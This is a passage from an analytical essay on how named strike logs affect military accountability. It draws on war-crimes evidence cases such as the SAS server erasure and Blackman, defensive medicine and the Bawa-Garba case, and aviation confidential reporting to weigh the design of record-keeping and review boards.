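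The larger limitation is that the warning covered only the age of the information. A commander could have bypassed it under their own name, believing that the site was still a naval building. The analyst's 2019 note recorded that it was a school. If each bypass had gone to the last few analysts who had examined the site, with a day to object, it might have reached the analyst who wrote that note.

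## When the record can convict the person who keeps it

A commander who must type a reason for bypassing a warning knows that a prosecutor might read it out in court. Supporters of such records hope this will make the commander check the target. But the commander could also type something harmless and settle the real question by phone. Doctors similarly worry about the notes they write on their own mistakes.

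### What a prosecutor could do with Averill's log

Suppose Colonel Averill's strike killed two children. To prove a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor would also have to show that Averill meant to attack civilians, or knew that the harm to them would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage.

The analyst's 14:27 message would help show knowledge, because it mentioned possible children five minutes before Averill approved the strike. But the analyst wrote only "possibly", and the log also records that the crew watched for three minutes and saw nobody, so the defence might want to use it too. The prosecutor would also need evidence that Averill had read the message. A typed reply such as "probably kids, but we can't lose the launcher" would be far more damaging.

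If the prosecutor also pursued Averill's general under command responsibility, reports of Averill's earlier strikes could show what the general knew. A general therefore has some reason to prefer short summaries.

The court must also accept the log as genuine. Usually someone who ran the system explains how it made and stored its entries. Since 2017, American federal rules have also let an expert certify a digital copy in writing, for example by comparing its hash with the original's. This shows that the copy is faithful, but not who was using Averill's console.

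Much of the log would be classified. American judges can let the government replace classified evidence with a summary. If a fair trial requires the original and the government refuses to release it, the judge can dismiss the charge, so secrecy can protect a guilty officer.

Averill could refuse to answer an investigator's questions, but a guilty officer may reasonably fear the form more than the interview because the log offers less protection. American courts generally apply the right against self-incrimination to forced testimony, not to the contents of papers that people wrote earlier voluntarily. Courts have also let prosecutors use some records that the law requires people to keep. It is less certain how they would treat a reason for killing someone that an officer typed under orders.

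### One man convicted, another mostly cleared

In September 2011 Sergeant Alexander Blackman, a British Royal Marine, shot a badly wounded Afghan insurgent in Helmand. Another marine's helmet camera recorded Blackman telling his men that this "doesn't go anywhere" and that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. Police later found the video on a marine's laptop during an unrelated investigation. A court martial found Blackman guilty of murder in 2013, and an appeal court reduced the conviction to manslaughter in 2017 because of his mental state.

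According to the judge's sentencing remarks, Blackman had first ordered his men to move the prisoner to a place where the headquarters' surveillance camera couldn't see them. This is unusually clear evidence that a soldier avoided an official record to hide a crime. He was convicted on the evidence of a recording that his own side had not asked anyone to make.

Records helped Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. The Yugoslavia tribunal sentenced him to 45 years in 2000, partly over a massacre in the village of Ahmići. Croatia had withheld wartime archives from the court, and many of the documents emerged only after a change of government. In 2004 the appeal judges considered this new evidence and found that he had not controlled the units responsible for the massacre. They overturned most of his convictions and cut the sentence to nine years. An innocent officer therefore has good reason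 to want a full archive, kept where his own government can't close it.

### The server at special forces headquarters

A record may be missing because somebody destroyed it, because nobody made it, because the order was spoken, or because it is in a safe that outsiders can't open. Britain's Afghanistan inquiry is examining the best-documented case of destruction.

The inquiry, which began in 2022, covers claims that the SAS, an elite army regiment, executed Afghans during night raids between 2010 and 2013. During an earlier investigation of such claims, Operation Northmoor, the Royal Military Police wanted a server from special forces headquarters. According to the BBC, the lead investigator, Major Jason Wright, wanted to seize it under police powers, but a superior told him not to. The headquarters then agreed in writing that nobody would modify or delete anything while it moved the data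 to a new system.

In 2016 a contractor ran a program called SDelete on the server. It permanently erased files that users had already deleted, which investigators might otherwise have recovered. The contractor said this made the move faster because nobody had to copy unwanted data.

The erasure and the broken promise are well established, but the motive is not. In the logbook, Wright allowed for either an error or an attempt to keep the data from the police. Wright also recorded that headquarters staff had wiped a laptop in 2010, the day before the police could recover it. Arab News reports that lawyers for a bereaved Afghan family allege that the data was deliberately deleted as part of a wide cover-up. In Forces News' *Royal Military Police told to 'take no action'*, the inquiry's own lawyer leaves open whether the erasure was a conspiracy or a mistake in moving the data.

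A contractor could easily have made this mistake without knowing about the promise. Wright then received instructions not to recover the data or investigate the deletion, and those are harder to explain innocently.

The erased server also had backups. The Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Chair's update* (2025) says the Ministry of Defence had told the inquiry that they did not exist. During public hearings in December 2023, someone told the inquiry where the backups were, and it later seized drives holding terabytes of data from special forces sites. Technical examination was still under way in March 2026.

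Barker (2026), in *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback*, reports that the ministry has since unexpectedly revealed another 97 million files and thought about 1,200 of them might be relevant. Overton (2026), in *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry*, reports that in October a military police investigator alleged that senior officers had prevented the examination of key evidence. The inquiry has yet to make findings on that allegation.

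Some records survive but may be false. The inquiry is comparing the official written accounts of raids with photographs from the scenes, according to its *Inquiry Newsletter Update March 2026* (2026). Specialists in wounds, ballistics and blood patterns first study the photographs, then answer set questions with access to the written accounts. The inquiry is also checking whether the same weapon appears at several raids, which would support the allegation that soldiers planted weapons beside the dead.

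### Footage that was lost, or that nobody filmed

In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up and killed at least 70 civilians. A commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, investigated the strike for the Dutch government, but the defence ministry told it that the aircraft's footage no longer existed. In 2025, after the commission had reported without the footage, the ministry found it. The discovery alone doesn't show whether the ministry had concealed the footage or just filed it badly.

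In 2021, the New York Times described a different kind of gap in the record. Former officials told the newspaper that Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell that directed attacks on Islamic State, had drone cameras turned away from targets shortly before weapons hit. If they are right, the cameras did not film the impacts, so there was no footage of them to delete. This remains an allegation, mostly from people the newspaper did not name.

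The newspaper also investigated a strike at Baghuz, in Syria, in March 2019. An Air Force lawyer at the air operations centre told the crews to preserve their video, and later alleged that the ground unit had made false log entries to cover up what it was doing. General Michael Garrett reviewed the strike for the Pentagon. In findings published in 2022, he counted 52 fighters and four civilians among the dead. He found serious faults in how the military had reported and reviewed the strike, but no breach of the law of war. Contrary to the lawyer's allegation, he also found no intent to conceal the strike. The review came from inside the American military, but Garrett had access to classified material that journalists lacked.

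### An argument about a spoken order

On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs. Two of the 11 people on board survived the first strike. Admiral Frank Bradley, who oversaw the operation, ordered a second strike that killed them.

The Washington Post's *Video shows second strike hit before survivors could flip naro-boat, lawmakers say* repeats the newspaper's earlier report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everybody on board, and that Admiral Bradley ordered the second strike to comply with it. Bloomberg Government's *Admiral Denies ‘Kill All’ Order in Boat Strike, Lawmakers Say* (2025) reports that Bradley told lawmakers there had been no "kill all" order. But in WPLG Local 10's *Navy admiral says Hegseth didn’t issue ‘kill’ order before secondary attack* (2025), a lawmaker named Smith summarizes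 the order as an instruction to destroy the drugs and kill the 11 people.

These accounts disagree less than they seem to. The New York Times's *Video Complicates U.S. Boat Strike Explanation* (2025) reports that Hegseth ordered the killing of the people transporting the drugs and had approved plans that allowed follow-up strikes. Bradley denied only that the order required killing survivors in any circumstances. The dispute is over the order's scope, so its exact wording matters. Congress has demanded the orders authorising the attacks as well as the video, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Hegseth says he’s weighing release of boat strike video* (2025). If the crucial part was only spoken, the written orders may not settle the dispute.

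Some lawmakers have seen the video, which shows the two men climbing onto the overturned hull and waving. Some viewers thought the men might be surrendering, while others thought they wanted rescue. Officers suggested that they might have been signalling to other traffickers. According to The Week's *Boat strike footage rattles some lawmakers*, CNN reported that officials had spent 41 minutes discussing what to do. A recording of that discussion would probably reveal more about intent than the video does.

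Hegseth refused to release the full video to the public. *Adm. Bradley tells lawmakers it's possible to release part of video* (Flaherty, 2025) reports that three Democrats said Bradley had told them parts could be released without exposing secrets. Bradley's command replied that releasing the version lawmakers saw would put sources and methods at risk, according to ABC News (2025). Like the unpublished Minab report, the video is a secret record that a later government or a court could still open. The watchdog American Oversight has called for an investigation into the potential deletion of boat strike records. In May 2026 it pointed to a Navy reference to an "ongoing investigation", but an investigation doesn't prove that anyone deleted records.

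Some orders are written down but never reach an official archive. On the day Bradley briefed lawmakers, a Pentagon watchdog faulted Hegseth for discussing an attack on Yemen over Signal, a private messaging app (Michigan Public, 2025). Signal can delete messages automatically after a set time.

### When silence pays

Blackman avoided a camera to hide a crime. None of the other cases proves that fear of prosecution made a record disappear, and most officers may realistically worry more about scandal or a lost promotion than about prosecution. Northmoor examined 675 allegations and referred nobody for prosecution, according to Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up*. In a related investigation, the police referred a soldier suspected of murdering a 12-year-old boy and three teenagers, but prosecutors decided the evidence was insufficient.

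Still, it is possible to work out when hiding a record would pay. Let *r* be the chance of conviction with the record and *s* the chance without it. Let *D* be the sentence for the strike, *g* the chance of punishment for the gap, and *G* the penalty for the gap. Silence pays when

(*r* − *s*) × *D* > *g* × *G*

Suppose an officer knows that a strike was a crime. The sentence would be ten years, and the chance of conviction is 30% with the record and 5% without it. Under American military law, wilfully neglecting a duty, such as keeping a log, normally carries at most six months' confinement. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years; suppose a court would give ten for this.

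| What the officer does | Expected months for the strike | Expected months for the gap | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the record | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Never makes it; courts punish one gap in five | 6 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Never makes it; courts punish every gap | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Destroys it; courts punish one case in five | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Destroys it; courts punish three cases in ten | 6 | 36 | 42 |

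A criminal no longer gains by destroying the record once courts punish more than one case in four. But the penalty for never making a record is so small that a criminal gains by not making one even if courts punish every gap, so a calculating criminal would turn the camera away rather than erase the film.

Most officers have no crime to hide and must decide what to record before they know how a strike will end. Suppose one strike in 50 kills civilians, and that in those cases a logged doubt adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a penalty as bad as losing 720 days' pay. Logging the doubt then costs Averill about three days' pay on average (0.02 × 0.2 × 720 = 2.9). If a reviewer checks one file in ten and fines officers 30 days' pay for leaving out a doubt, silence also costs three days' pay on average. So regular checks and a small penalty could be enough to get honest officers to record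 their doubts, though only a severe penalty would deter an officer who is hiding a crime.

The reviewer can impose that fine only if something else, such as the chat, shows that the doubt existed. If the analyst raised it in a corridor, Averill can leave the box empty without being fined. The calculation also leaves out the protection that a logged doubt gives an officer who dealt with it properly.

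The numbers are invented, and few officers would do this arithmetic. Loyalty to the unit may matter more to them than any sentence. But hiding a record often requires help, and anyone involved may later talk, as somebody did about the server backups.

### What might keep the record in existence

Automatic recording prevents people with something to hide from choosing what goes on the record. If the targeting system saves every message and screen, Averill can't leave out the analyst's doubt. The objection is that people will move the conversation elsewhere, as Blackman moved his prisoner. A force could reduce this by telling crews to act only on orders repeated on a recorded channel. That rule would need an exception for troops under fire, and crews could abuse it, since some strike cells have allegedly misused the self-defence label already. Constant recording may also discourage the frank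 talk that helped investigators at Kunduz.

Sending a copy straight to an archive outside the unit would preserve the record even if the unit later erased its own copy. The British backups are a good argument for this, although they survived at special forces sites and reached the inquiry only through a tip. An outside archive would be a target for spies. It might also not be very independent, since the British military police were outside special forces and still held back from seizing the server. The archive's staff would need a legal duty to hand over material and a catalogue that outsiders could check, so that nobody could claim a recording was lost while the archive still had it.

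Heavier penalties for gaps would change the sums in the table. But equipment fails in war. At Kunduz a data link broke and the troops ran short of batteries. Punishing individuals for such gaps would be unfair and might encourage them to invent entries. It seems better to penalise the institution, for instance by suspending a unit's planned strikes until its recorder works. Congress tried something like this in the boat case by threatening to withhold a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until its committees got the unedited video (Flaherty and O'Brien, 2025, *Lawmakers move to compel Hegseth to release military video*). Hegseth soon agreed to show it to committee members, though he was under pressure from both parties anyway. Losing travel money would also be too small a penalty to force the release of a sufficiently damaging video.

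A court can also draw an adverse inference, assuming that a missing record would have hurt the side that lost it. This makes some sense, because people with records that clear them usually produce them. But in a criminal trial, it could convict Averill because a contractor erased a file. It suits claims against states better, and the European Court of Human Rights already makes strong presumptions against a state when someone dies in custody and only the authorities know what happened. American federal courts are stricter about lost electronic evidence in civil cases. A judge may tell a jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. The British server shows how hard that intent can be to prove.

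The last remedy is limited immunity. The Ministry of Defence's *Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan* (2023), a letter to all staff, sets out promises to witnesses. If a soldier's evidence to the inquiry shows that he earlier lied or kept quiet about misconduct, prosecutors will not use that evidence against him for the lie or the silence. The promises also cover people who broke security rules by keeping documents, although officials may still consider discipline case by case for the most secret papers. This protection could lead people to hand over private copies like the video used to convict Blackman.

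The promises of immunity do not cover the killings, so they give the least protection to the people who know most about what happened. AOAV's *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings* (2026) reports how common refusal has been. Wider immunity might persuade more soldiers to talk, but it could let a murderer go free.

Immunity could also ruin a prosecution by accident. In 1989 an American jury convicted Oliver North, a former White House aide, of offences that included destroying documents about secret arms sales to Iran. An appeal court set the convictions aside because trial witnesses might have drawn on testimony North had given to Congress under immunity, and prosecutors later dropped the case. To avoid this, investigators would have to collect and seal their other evidence before the immune witness speaks, which is much easier if someone else already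 holds the log.

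## Records and blame in medicine and aviation

Critics of named sign-off cite doctors who order needless tests because they fear lawsuits, while supporters cite airlines, which record almost everything and rarely crash. Doctors and pilots both make decisions that can kill and leave detailed records, but the rules on who may use those records are quite different.

### When patients can sue

Defensive medicine is care that doctors give or withhold mainly to avoid legal trouble. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed Pennsylvania specialists in six fields where lawsuits are common, including obstetrics and neurosurgery. Of the 824 who replied, 93% said they practised defensively at least sometimes. Among those who described their latest defensive act, 43% mentioned a scan the patient didn't need. Of all respondents, 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for instance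 by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients with complicated medical problems.

The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (2005), a page from the study's funder, notes that the specialists studied paid the most for liability insurance. They therefore had a reason to exaggerate, and one unnecessary scan was enough to count as defensive medicine. More recently, emergency doctors in Türkiye listed fuller documentation among their most common defensive practices, according to *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*. Defensive documentation is closer to what critics fear in a strike cell, although fuller notes may also help the next doctor.

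The American military health system allows a better test than asking doctors about themselves. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarises research by the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, who used records from 2003 to 2013. Active-duty troops could then sue over care at a civilian hospital but not over care from military doctors on a base, while their families could sue in either place. Frakes and Gruber compared the troops' care on and off base, and used the families' care to allow for other differences between the hospitals. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and troops had to go elsewhere.

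Troops who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, measured by spending, and 22% less diagnostic testing. Deaths and readmissions were no worse. Frakes and Gruber call this "suggestive evidence" in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). The troops were also healthier than most patients, so a small harm from skipped tests could have gone unnoticed.

The study shows that doctors behave differently when a patient can use the record against them in court. It can't show the effect of signing the record, because a military doctor presumably wrote the same kind of notes, under the same name, for a soldier who couldn't sue and a soldier's wife who could.

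Fear of lawsuits doesn't always lead to more treatment. Frakes and Gruber (2020), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, found that doctors with immunity performed more caesareans, about 4% more according to MIT News. Gruber's explanation is that a doctor who fears blame for causing harm may do less. A named record could likewise push Colonel Averill towards a strike or away from one. But Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?* reports that obstetricians who performed relatively more caesareans were less likely to face a claim. If caesareans do reduce claims, doctors who feared lawsuits should have performed more of them. Perhaps doctors misjudge what protects them, or perhaps obstetricians who perform more caesareans have different patients.

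### The doctor whose notes nobody read out

In February 2011 Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy with Down's syndrome, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the most senior junior doctor on the children's wards, had missed the diagnosis. According to *Reflective practice* (Bower, 2018), she had just returned from 14 months of maternity leave, the team was three doctors short that day, and a computer failure was delaying test results. The hospital's own report identified 79 actions to take and no single root cause.

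A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, and the judge gave her a suspended prison sentence. A tribunal suspended her from practice for a year. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, thought the suspension too lenient and persuaded a court to strike her off in January 2018. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August.

Many doctors came to believe that prosecutors had used her reflective journal against her. Trainee doctors keep such journals to learn from their mistakes, and supervisors read them. Her defence organisation and the prosecution service both denied that the journal was used against her, according to Bower. Her supervisor had mentioned her reflections at the trial, but to support her.

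The belief changed what people wrote. Emery, Jackson and Herrick (2021), in *Trainee engagement with reflection in online portfolios*, interviewed seven trainee family doctors and four trainers in South Yorkshire between March and June 2018, while Bawa-Garba was still struck off. All seven trainees had become more careful about what they recorded. One said that writing about avoidable mistakes had been the most useful kind of reflection, and that it would now stop. One trainer was advising trainees to leave out entries with legal implications. The sample was 11 people from one training scheme, interviewed at the height of the anger over the case, and nobody compared their journals from before and after it. Still, the trainees had little reason to invent losses to their own education.

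Even the summary of that study states that her journal informed the GMC's investigation. Bower found no mention of the journal in the tribunal's decision. The government's review of such prosecutions, led by the surgeon Sir Norman Williams, heard that she had chosen to share some reflections with the tribunal to show what she had learned.

Williams's panel heard that some groups of doctors had stopped reflecting on their practice or recording their reflections (Department of Health and Social Care, *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare*, 2018). Doctors feared that the GMC would force them to hand over incriminating notes, but nobody gave the panel an example of this happening. According to barristers at 2 Hare Court (2018), the GMC had never used its power to demand such notes. Prosecutors had charged 47 healthcare professionals with gross negligence manslaughter since 1994, or about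 two a year. Courts convicted 23 of them, and four of those convictions were overturned on appeal.

So a false story about the use of one record was enough to make other people stop keeping theirs. An armed force should expect the same, especially since secrecy makes such a story hard to correct. If officers hear that a colonel lost a command over an honest remark in the chat, they may stop making such remarks, even if the colonel lost it for another reason.

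The doctors' fear had some basis. Bower warns that in a civil case, a patient's lawyers can obtain a doctor's reflections on a specific incident, and 2 Hare Court thought employers were more likely than the regulator to pass notes on. The panel refused to recommend legal privilege, which would have kept reflections out of court. It argued that courts should see all relevant evidence and that no other profession had such protection. Instead, it proposed removing the GMC's power to demand reflections and its right to appeal against lenient tribunal decisions.

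NHS England's *Williams Review into Gross Negligence Manslaughter in Healthcare* (2019) says the government accepted all of the review's recommendations. But the agreement the panel wanted between police, prosecutors and health bodies appeared only in December 2024, Smyth told Parliament in *Healthcare Incidents* (2024). By June 2026 the government planned to let the General Medical Council (GMC) keep its right of appeal, and the BMA's *Reform the GMC to protect patients and doctors* (2026) announced that the doctors' union was taking legal action. The government opened another consultation on the oversight of these decisions in December. An officer might reasonably ask whether a promise about strike logs would still hold under the next defence secretary.

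### A waiver for near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to a 1974 crash that exposed a failure to share information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can take away a pilot's licence, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon arranged for NASA, which has no such power, to receive the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the programme works.

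Suppose a pilot climbs above the altitude that a controller assigned:

1. The pilot sends NASA an account, with a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt. It keeps no copy, and it deletes anything in the account that could identify the people involved.
3. The FAA does not ask for the report or use it for enforcement.
4. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still record one, but the pilot can produce the receipt to avoid a fine or suspension.

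The waiver applies only if the pilot acted inadvertently, reported within ten days and had no violation on record in the previous five years. It does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence. NASA sends reports about crimes to the Justice Department and reports about accidents to crash investigators, in both cases with the names still on them.

The American aviation reporting system stops protecting pilots once people have been killed, so it offers no precedent for giving officers immunity after a strike kills civilians. The comparison works for near misses. Averill could file a report after approving a strike that the crew abandoned when a child came out of the door, and the force might learn, before anyone died, that its imagery was out of date.

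Pilots often file reports to obtain the waiver, according to AOPA. Boldmethod, a pilot-training site, puts the total at more than 1.5 million reports. Eisenbraun, in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, asked early on whether immunity was the "vital provision". The waiver's effect is hard to separate from that of confidentiality because pilots get both together. The FAA states that nobody has breached that confidentiality under NASA's management, and this record of half a century may reassure pilots more than the rules themselves.

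### What happens to cockpit recordings

A cockpit voice recorder automatically records what the pilots say. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. States must not release the recordings for other uses unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to the current investigation and future ones. A prosecutor may therefore get a recording, but only after the authority has considered whether releasing it would make pilots speak less freely. American law also bars crash investigators from releasing the audio to the public, though they can publish relevant parts of a transcript.

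Many cockpit voice recorders overwrite anything more than two hours old, so a pilot's complaint about a controller normally disappears after an uneventful flight. A strike cell's chat, however, may stay on a server for years.

A strike cell couldn't safely copy the two-hour loop, because the recording might be overwritten before anyone recognized a mistake. People know at once when an airliner crashes, but the Pentagon took more than two weeks to admit its mistake in Kabul. A strike cell could more easily adopt the rule on releasing recordings. Averill's force could let safety investigators hear everything and require a judge to approve any other use, after weighing the parents' and the prosecutor's interests against the effect on future crews.

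### Where just culture draws its line

European Union law on aviation reporting defines a just culture as one in which front-line staff are not punished for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. For doubtful cases, the psychologist James Reason popularised a test of whether someone else with the same training would have done the same thing in the same position.

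Suppose Averill approves the truck strike after the crew watches the north door for three minutes. If most experienced colonels would also have approved it, punishing Averill would be unfair and leave the next colonel just as likely to make the same mistake. If Averill instead reads "possibly children", tells the crew not to look, and approves the strike, hardly any experienced colonels would have done the same.

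The test works badly when a whole command has the same bad habit. If most senior commanders would have bypassed the Minab warnings to save time, then every commander who reportedly did so passes the test. That is a good reason to look at whoever set the pace, but just culture is mainly a rule for front-line staff and gives little guidance on generals.

It also matters who applies the test. English law already reserved gross negligence manslaughter for conduct that was "truly exceptionally bad". The jury decided that Bawa-Garba's errors met that standard, but thousands of doctors thought they could have made the same errors on such a shift. A colonel may accept the test in principle and still not trust a general, or a civilian jury, to distinguish mistakes made on a bad day from recklessness.

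### How much safety comes from reporting

The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell 83% between 1998 and 2008, while all this was in place. That figure comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry that uses safety data to choose its priorities.

Reporting deserves only part of the credit for safer flying, and nobody can say how much. Engines became more reliable, simulators improved, and airlines trained junior pilots to challenge captains. Around the time of the Dulles crash, the FAA also ordered airlines to fit devices that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground. These devices address the same danger as the reports, so comparing accidents before and after 1975 can't separate their effects. The number of reports can't measure safety either, since pilots may file more because flying has become more dangerous or because they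 trust NASA more.

Reporting can help show where a danger lies, but someone still has to act on it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined existing records from about the previous three years and found more than 15,000 occasions on which a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. An armed force could collect thousands of honest near-miss reports and ignore them in the same way.

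### Defensive records in armies

The best evidence of defensive documentation in an armed force comes from Australia. In 2020 Paul Brereton, a judge and Army Reserve general, completed an inquiry for the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force. It found credible information that special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. It also found that the reports units sent up after their missions had come to read like boilerplate, and that their writers routinely embellished them to show compliance with the rules of engagement and avoid questions from headquarters.

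Some soldiers also carried spare weapons to photograph beside the dead, so that the record would falsely show the dead had been armed. Brereton thought this had probably begun as a way for soldiers to avoid scrutiny after lawfully killing someone who turned out to be unarmed. Others later used it to conceal murder.

Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, of the US Army War College, report in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015) that officers certified training that had not taken place, and that their superiors knew it. An earlier study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of required training into 256 available days, which nobody could do. Wong and Gerras relied on conversations with officers, so they can't say how common each kind of false entry is. But their finding is a reason for caution about adding a signature to every stage of a strike, because officers who have learned to sign for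 impossible training may treat a strike form the same way when they have 300 targets to approve.

Neither inquiry compared units with and without named records. The Australian reports concerned soldiers on the ground, who could often choose what headquarters saw, while a drone crew can't easily alter the video it records.

### Two investigations of one crash

The American armed forces already keep safety investigations separate from discipline when their own aircraft crash. After a serious accident, the Air Force convenes a safety board, which can promise witnesses confidentiality. Commanders may not use what those witnesses say to discipline people, though a witness who deliberately lies loses the protection. A separate accident board then interviews people again without promising confidentiality. It writes a public report, and commanders can use its evidence for discipline.

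In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force did not have to give confidential witness statements to the companies that an injured pilot was suing over his ejection equipment. The Air Force had argued that witnesses would be less frank if others could read what they said.

Something similar for Averill's strike might look like this.

| Material | Safety board | Accountability board |
| --- | --- | --- |
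| Video, chat and approval entry | Sees all of it | Sees all of it |
| Averill's confidential interview | Sees it | Never sees it |
| Averill's second interview, after a warning about rights | May see it | Sees it |
| Final report | Goes to whoever can fix the fault | Goes to commanders and prosecutors, with a version for the parents |

This could help a force discover why officers make the same mistakes. An officer might tell the safety board, but probably not a disciplinary board, that everyone bypasses the warnings because the general counts targets every evening.

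However, the split protects only what people say afterwards. The reason Averill typed at 14:32 would go to both boards, just as data from a crashed jet does, so Averill would have as much incentive as before to write it defensively. To protect that entry too, the force would need something like the rule on cockpit recordings, and prosecutors would object that the entry is some of their best evidence of what Averill knew.

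The legal duty to investigate suspected war crimes also means that the safety board could never be the only inquiry. It would have to pass on evidence of a crime, as NASA does, and Averill would need to know this before speaking. The Pentagon's accident rules are a partial precedent. For friendly fire, where American troops hit their own side, they require a legal investigation and allow a safety investigation as well. Extending this arrangement to civilian deaths would require more investigators.

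### Who is on the plane

Reporting faults protects pilots themselves, since a pilot who hides one may be on board when it next appears. Doctors don't share their patients' danger, but they are trying to help them, and relatives can complain, sue or go to the newspapers. A drone crew usually faces no danger from its own mistake, and it wasn't working for the people it killed. Averill may care a great deal about the children behind the door, but the force can't rely on self-preservation to get mistakes reported.

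Williams's panel observed that deaths in aviation are few enough for a national body to investigate, but unexpected deaths in hospitals are too common for that. In war, mistakes are also harder to notice, because killing is the purpose of the work. A force may count a dead civilian as a dead fighter and record the strike as a success, in which case nobody would file a near-miss report.

The people at risk have little say in how a strike is reviewed. Williams heard from bereaved families before proposing any protection for doctors. The committee that advises NASA on its reporting system draws its members from aviation and government, but passengers can at least vote and choose another airline. Nobody represents the family beside the truck when officers decide what counts as an honest mistake. A force that adopted the two-board system could give an outside organisation the right to submit names,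 photographs and witness accounts to both boards, and require the boards to answer in writing. Without a right like this, confidentiality would let Averill speak candidly but leave the parents knowing even less than before.
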